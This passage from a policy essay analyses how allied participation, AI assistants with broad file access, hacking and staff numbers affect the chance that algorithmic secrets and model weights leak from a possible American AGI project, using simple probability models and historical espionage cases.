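Companies usually count only people as holders of a secret, which no longer works well when staff use AI assistants to write code, search documents and run experiments. An assistant is more useful if it can read everything, so a company may give it access to several projects whose human members can't see one another's files.

In RAND's invented company, Dr Chen could then skip her manager and ask the assistant how the ALPINE recipe works. Unless the software checked what she was allowed to know, it might tell her. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried about this. A hacker who took over Chen's account could ask the same question without knowing which files to look for.

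The problem is harder to fix if the company has trained the assistant on its own code and research notes. The assistant may then be able to repeat a secret without opening any file, so cutting off its file access would not help. Its weights could contain descriptions of many methods, and a thief who stole the weights could ask the assistant about each one. RAND's level 2 therefore already requires companies to control which secret methods they use as training data.

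At level 4, the company would ban assistants that run on outside computers. An AI company could still run a separate copy of its own model for each project and give each copy access only to that project's files. This would preserve the compartments, but researchers would lose an assistant that could spot connections between projects.

Assistants could also make some secrets safer. If an assistant can apply a recipe correctly, fewer people may need to read it. Competitors can't hire an assistant away, and the company can record every question that staff ask it. When an employee leaves, the company can close their account at once, though it can't remove what they remember. These benefits depend largely on companies setting up controls before they give assistants wide access, and competition pushes companies to give the access first.

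### The case against giving up

Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from a capable state, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. He understands why they think so but believes they underestimate what good security can do.

He points out that nobody has ever destroyed San Francisco or New York with a stolen nuclear weapon, although some people would like to. Governments have spent billions of dollars guarding these weapons while keeping them ready for use. His other example is the private keys that secure online shopping and email. Some would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe.

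The second example shows that small secrets are not always hard to protect, since a private key can take up less space than a paragraph of text. But nobody has to understand a key to use it, so it can stay inside a locked machine that signs messages on request. A researcher who wants to improve a training method usually has to understand it, and will then remember it.

Brundage is optimistic mainly about protecting weights, which few people need to handle directly. A company could strictly limit what leaves its data centres and require several people to approve any transfer of weights. He wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing such protections, so that no company has to slow down and pay for them alone.

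He thinks losing methods matters less, because a thief still needs chips to use them. If the United States keeps its best weights secure and has more chips than its rivals, it can lose many of its methods and still have the best models.

This is a good argument against total pessimism, but it is most persuasive when the rival has few chips. A rival with plenty of chips does not need to steal American weights, because it can use stolen methods to train its own models.

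## What each additional allied participant adds to the risk

A rival with plenty of chips would gain a great deal from one well-placed source inside an American project to build AGI. Admitting British, Japanese or Dutch participants would give the rival more people to approach. The argument that AI secrets are harder to protect implies that each of them would add more risk than an extra participant in a nuclear weapons project. But if Marc Andreessen is right that American AI companies already leak everything, a few more people would add little risk.

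These views can both be correct about different projects. The risk added by one more participant, called the marginal leak risk, depends on how many people already know the secrets and how likely each is to leak them. It depends even more on what the new participant can see.

### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose N people know a secret, and each has the same probability p of leaking it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that one person keeps quiet is 1 − p. The chance that everyone does is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so

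Chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Nobody knows the value of p for an AI project, so the numbers in this table are only illustrations. Each row shows the effect of adding 100 allied participants who are as trustworthy as the project's existing staff.

| People at the start | Yearly chance that each leaks | Chance of a leak before | Chance after adding 100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
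| 2,000 | 0.001 | 86.5% | 87.8% | 1.3 points |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 63.2% | 65.0% | 1.8 points |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 18.1% | 18.9% | 0.8 points |
| 200 | 0.0005 | 9.5% | 13.9% | 4.4 points |
| 200 | 0.0001 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 point |

A loosely run company might have 2,000 people and a p of 0.001, and a small closed project 200 people and a p of 0.0005. Adding the same number of allies increases the risk more than three times as much in the small project, even though each ally there is only half as likely to leak.

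The company should expect about two leaks a year, so the average wait for the first would be about six months. Adding a hundred allies would shorten that wait by about nine days. In the small project, adding them would shorten the average wait from ten years to less than seven.

Allies therefore usually add more risk to a more secure project. Cutting the number of people with access increases the risk each newcomer adds. Better vetting can raise or lower the allies' contribution, because it makes the secret more likely to survive without them but also makes them less likely to leak it. With 2,000 people, cutting each person's annual chance of leaking, p, from 0.001 to 0.0005 raises the allies' contribution, but cutting it further to 0.0001 lowers it. One extra person adds p × (1 − p)^N to the risk of a project with N people. This is largest when p is about 1 ÷ N, which means the project already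 expects about one leak a year.

The allies may also be more likely to leak than the existing staff. If the 100 newcomers to the small project each had a p of 0.002, four times the usual figure, the chance of a leak would rise from 9.5 to 25.9 per cent. Admitting 400 people vetted to the project's own standard would have the same effect. The Manhattan Project took this kind of risk when it accepted Britain's assurance about Fuchs without checking him itself. An American background check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers, so an AGI project in a hurry might also rely on an ally's assurance.

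### Hackers and allied networks

A rival can also steal secrets by hacking, without help from anyone inside. Let h be the chance that hackers succeed in a given year. If this is independent of what the staff do, then

Chance that the secret gets out = 1 − (1 − h) × (1 − p)^N

Allies add less risk when hacking is likely to succeed, because they can't give away a secret that the rival has already stolen. If h is 50 per cent, the 100 allies add 2.2 percentage points to the small project's risk instead of 4.4. If h is 90 per cent, they add only 0.4.

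This supports the view that allies hardly matter, at least while hackers can easily get in. But a government project is supposed to make hacking harder. Situational Awareness quotes an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably steal the weights of an AGI model from a private company if this were its top priority, even after a crash security programme. The expert thought that getting the chance below 10 per cent would more or less require a government project. This is one person's judgement, and it concerns weights rather than algorithmic secrets. But if the methods for stealing both are similar, moving from a company to a government project would make allies matter much more.

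The formula also assumes that adding allies doesn't change h. That is reasonable if they work in the project's buildings on its computers, but less so if they take documents back to a ministry in London or Tokyo. Suppose h is 10 per cent in the small project, which makes the total risk 18.6 per cent. A hundred allies working on site would raise the total risk to 22.5 per cent. Ten allies whose own poorly defended network doubled h to 20 per cent would raise the total risk to 28 per cent.

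A project should therefore count the places where an insight is stored as well as the people who know it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization partly because it reduces both the number of devices and systems that hold an insight and the number of people who know all of it. The American government's own network is not always the safer one, either. Situational Awareness lists the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government among the successes of state hackers.

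### Counting leaks as well as chances

The formula doesn't count leaks after the first. That would be reasonable for a secret that loses all its value once a rival learns it, but an AGI project would keep producing new secrets, so later leaks would matter too. The expected number of leaks, N × p, includes them. Each new person adds p to this number, however many leaks the project has already had.

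This measure reverses the comparison between the two projects. The 100 allies add 0.1 expected leaks a year to the loosely run company and 0.05 to the small closed project, because each ally is twice as likely to leak in the company.

Which measure is better depends on how much a later leak adds. A second spy who can read the same files as the first may tell the rival little new, but one on a separate team may double what the rival learns. Suppose the company's 2,000 people belong to ten teams that share no secrets, and ten of the allies join each team. The chance that a particular team leaks in a year rises from 18.1 to about 19 per cent. The allies therefore increase the risk to each team's work, even though the company was almost certain to leak something without them.

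The project also keeps producing new secrets, so an ally who joins after a large theft could still do serious harm by becoming the next source of leaks, especially if the project had caught the previous source.

A second leak of the same secret can still help a rival by confirming the first, as it helped the Soviet Union when Hall and Fuchs separately described the plutonium bomb. If an AI method works only in very large training runs, a second source could persuade the rival to risk $100 million trying it.

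A company that is almost certain to leak something every year can still have many secrets that a rival has not obtained. Andreessen's claim is therefore a reason to disregard the risk that allies add only if the rival already has complete and lasting access.

### A formula from the study of conspiracy theories

The best-known attempt to estimate p comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long large groups could hide things such as a faked moon landing. He based his estimates on three real secrets that came out:

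- PRISM was an internet surveillance programme run by America's National Security Agency (NSA). Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed it in 2013. Grimes assumed that 30,000 people had kept it secret for six years.
- In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Grimes assumed that up to 6,700 people had concealed this for 25 years.
- The FBI's crime laboratory used unsound forensic tests that helped convict innocent people. Grimes assumed that 500 people had known for six years.

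He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time each secret came out, and worked backwards to find p. The value of p was about 4 in a million per year for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI case.

Using the lowest estimate, Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 per cent risk of exposure. For ten years, the limit was about 1,250. Doubling the time halves the limit because the risk depends mostly on the number of people multiplied by how long they keep the secret.

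His estimates vary too widely to settle the question about allies. In a project with 2,000 people, the annual chance of a leak is 0.8 per cent under his lowest estimate and 39 per cent under his highest. Adding 100 allies would raise that chance by 0.04 percentage points under the lowest estimate and 1.5 under the highest.

Grimes treated 1 − (1 − p)^N as the average number of leaks a year rather than the chance of a leak that year, although the expression can never exceed one, however many people know the secret. This makes almost no difference when the risk is small. But for a company with 2,000 people and a p of 0.001, his version gives a 58 per cent chance of a leak in the first year instead of 86.5 per cent.

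Robbins (2017) raised more serious objections in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, arguing that three cases were far too few and that the numbers of people were guesses. The PRISM figure covers the NSA's entire workforce, including janitors, while the number who knew about the program might have been in the hundreds or even tens. If only 300 people knew, the same method would give a p about 100 times as high.

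Robbins also noticed that some of Grimes's curves showed the total chance of exposure falling as the conspirators died, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes corrected the equation in *Correction* (2016) and pointed out that his main conclusions had assumed a constant number of people. A critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* replied that if such a large mistake left the conclusions unchanged, Grimes could not have tested the model properly.

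The correction matters for an AGI project that grows over time, because the risk has to be added up year by year. If 200 people know the secrets in the first year, 300 in the second and 400 in the third, the total is 900 person-years. With a p of 0.0005 per person per year, the chance of at least one leak over the three years is about 36 per cent.

Hagen (2022) pointed out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes had studied only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so his sample could make people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. Grimes also counted everyone at an institution, which makes people look better at keeping secrets, because many employees never knew the secret and so could not have leaked it. Hagen thought a few hundred people might have been able to reveal a faked moon landing, compared with the 411,000 NASA employees in Grimes's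 calculation.

Hagen also argued that exposure doesn't always defeat a conspiracy, since the plotters may already have got what they wanted. Many AI secrets could likewise leak after they have served their purpose. A project that needs to protect a method for six months can tolerate a leak probability p that would be too high over 25 years.

The three cases also involve a different kind of leak from espionage. Snowden wanted the public to know about PRISM, but a spy wants the project to believe that nothing has leaked. Someone who would never talk to a journalist might still help a foreign government for money, and someone who exposes wrongdoing might refuse to help a spy.

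Los Alamos is probably a better guide, though a rough one. Over a little more than two years, three of its Americans are known to have spied, which gives a p of around 0.0007. But communism gave the wartime spies a motive that few AI researchers share, and some spies may have gone undetected.

Any single value of p leaves out large differences between people. Grimes kept the same approach in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which describes leaking as "memoryless", meaning that somebody who has kept quiet for ten years is as likely to leak next year as somebody who joined yesterday. But a person's likelihood of leaking can change when they run into debt, fall out with their manager or change jobs. People may also leak together, if one foreign agency recruits several of them or one friend persuades another.

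The model is still useful for seeing how vetting, hacking and the number of participants affect one another, but not for estimating the risk of a real project.

### What the proposals say about allies

Few writers have examined how allied access would affect the security of an AGI project, and the main proposals do not estimate how many people would have access. The closest discussion is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which compares one project with several. It uses "Western" mostly to mean American, so it does not directly discuss allies, but its reasoning applies to them.

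A single project has fewer security systems for attackers to break into than several separate companies do, and it can spend more on each one and get more help from the government. However, some weak points increase with the total size of the effort, such as the number of people or buildings. If a single project became much bigger than the separate companies combined, it could have more weak points than they had. A joint project with several allies could easily grow that large.

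Forethought also expects a single project to attract more serious attacks, perhaps before it is ready for them. It concludes that the weights would probably be harder to steal but that China would put more effort into stealing them, and it does not know which effect would be larger. Terrorists and weaker states would probably find theft more difficult, because they can't increase their efforts as much as China can. A purely American project would provoke much of the same reaction, so not all of this extra danger comes from including allies.

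The later proposal for an international project, also from Forethought, is more favourable to allies. It would include Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, partly because they and the US already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. It weighs the possible harm to security against several advantages: the US would gain foreign talent, money and a secure supply of chips, and top American researchers might be more willing to join an international project, and to accept its tiresome security rules, than to work for one government.

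Its plan would give the US 52 per cent of the votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, but the most important ones, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Half the data centres would be outside the US. Each of these would need its own guards, technicians and network connections, and might hold training code that a hacker could copy.

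Other governments and companies could buy shares later. The proposal encourages China to join, though not as a founding member, so the main country the project was trying to keep out could become a participant. This could work only if members received money, votes or services without automatically getting access to training methods.

The proposal would also divide the encrypted weights among the founding members, if that proves technically feasible, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the members to agree. This is mainly meant to stop the US from taking over the project, but it could also make theft harder. Suppose there are nine founding members and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of having its part stolen. A thief who needs six of the nine parts would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of success, compared with 10 per cent if one country held everything.

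The real protection would be weaker, because the project has to put the weights together whenever it runs the model. But the example shows that adding participants can sometimes make theft less likely. Methods are much harder to protect this way. A project can divide a long training recipe among several teams, but it can't usefully split up a short rule that they all need to understand.

A project could give allies votes and kill switches and still reach RAND's security level 5, but not if it routinely shared its best methods with allied researchers.

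The closest thing to an estimate of how many people have access to algorithmic secrets is Aschenbrenner's contrast between the thousands who had it in 2024 and the dozens who needed it. Adding ten allied researchers would be a large increase if an AGI project cut access to dozens of people, but would barely change the total if thousands kept it.

### Researchers and inspectors

The number of allied participants is a misleading measure of risk because some jobs expose people to far more secrets than others. A Dutch researcher who helps design training runs may learn several valuable methods a month, while a Dutch official who can shut down a data centre in an emergency may never learn any.

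| Allied participant | What the job requires | What they could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher on the training team | Current methods, code and results of failed experiments | New methods for as long as they stay |
| Safety tester | Use of the model | Its answers, and perhaps clues about its training |
| Data-centre inspector | Number of chips, electricity use and length of training runs | How much compute the project uses |
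| Board member | Plans, test results and assessments of risk | What works and when it may be ready |
| Holder of a kill switch or part of the encrypted weights | Their own switch or part | Very little about methods |

Suppose 100 allied participants join. Ten are researchers who each see half the secret methods, and the other 90 have jobs that each reveal about 1 per cent of them. If all 100 are equally likely to leak, the expected loss is about the same as from adding six people with full access. The researchers account for about five of those six (10 × 0.5) and the other 90 for about one (90 × 0.01).

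Allies can do several useful jobs without knowing how to train a model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a separate verification project to develop technology for checking whether countries obey an agreement to limit AI. It also recommends a team, separate from the people who manage the risks, to estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage of development. Allied experts could do some of this work, though a good auditor may sometimes need to see exactly how a model was made.

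Even ordinary inspection can reveal algorithmic secrets. An inspector who measured a training run's compute and knew the model's size could work out how much text the project had used. At the time of Chinchilla, those figures would have revealed a valuable secret. A project could avoid this by telling inspectors only whether a run stayed below an agreed limit, if they could verify that without the exact figures.

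The distinction between researchers and inspectors also helps compare AI with nuclear weapons. Moscow had to wait four years for the plutonium it needed to use its stolen design, but a Chinese company could use an allied researcher's leak in its next training run.

Adding a researcher to an AI project is plausibly more dangerous than adding one to a nuclear weapons project, provided that the rival has enough chips and the method would otherwise have stayed secret for a while. Fuchs and Khan were exceptions in the nuclear case, since both leaked ways of making fissile material. The claim is much weaker for inspectors. IAEA inspectors can count plutonium without learning how to design a bomb, and most AI inspectors could do their jobs without learning how to train a model.

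### Allies who already work there

One reply to worries about including allies is that many of their people already work in the American AI industry. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and Aschenbrenner names London alongside San Francisco as a place from which China would take AI secrets. If MacroPolo's figures are right, researchers from outside both the US and China make up about a quarter of the top AI specialists working in America. Some of these researchers come from the countries that Forethought wants as founding members.

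If an AGI project hired the companies' existing teams, formally admitting allies might add few people who didn't already know its secrets. If 70 of the 100 allied participants in the small project already knew them, only 30 would be new, and the chance of a leak would rise from 9.5 to 10.9 per cent instead of to 13.9 per cent.

This reply is good if the alternative is to let the companies continue as they are, but weaker if the alternative is an American project that admits only citizens with US clearances. Such a project would send the 70 allied researchers away. They would still remember what they had learned, but they would stop learning new methods, so choosing to keep them would add risk.

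A British employee of an American company usually has a contract that forbids telling the British government about training methods. A representative of that government joins the project partly to report back, and may have to brief a minister, an intelligence agency and several advisers. If ten representatives each briefed nine different colleagues, 100 more people would know the project's plans, but its own list would show only ten of them. The project could limit this by letting officials read documents on site and agreeing in advance what they could pass on.

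Foreign staff may also come under pressure from home, or feel torn if their government disagrees with the US government. Excluding them all would be a crude solution, since foreign intelligence agencies can also bribe or blackmail Americans.

### If allies stay outside

Allied countries would still be interested in AGI if the US ran its project alone. Forethought suggests that they could threaten to build their own, and compares such a project to Airbus, the European aircraft maker. They could also forbid their citizens to work on American projects. Researchers who already knew American methods might then take those methods home to a project that the US had less control over.

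Excluding allies could cause more leaks than admitting them if they respond by starting their own project with weaker security. Suppose the small American project has 200 people, each with a probability p of 0.0005 of leaking in a year. If 100 allies join with the same p, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 13.9 per cent. If they instead start their own project, where p is 0.001, the chance of at least one leak across the two projects is 18.1 per cent.

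Britain decided to build its own bomb after the US shut it out, so it is plausible that an excluded ally would start a separate project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also warns that security measures can backfire if they drive scientists out of a conscientious project. Those scientists might join a less careful one.

But a leak from an allied project would matter less if that project were well behind the American one. The strongest models currently come from American and Chinese companies, and the allies have far fewer chips than the US. Admitting allied researchers to prevent a second project makes sense only if the allies could build one with secrets worth stealing. If they could not, the US could offer them votes, inspections and access to finished models while restricting the training methods to a much smaller group.
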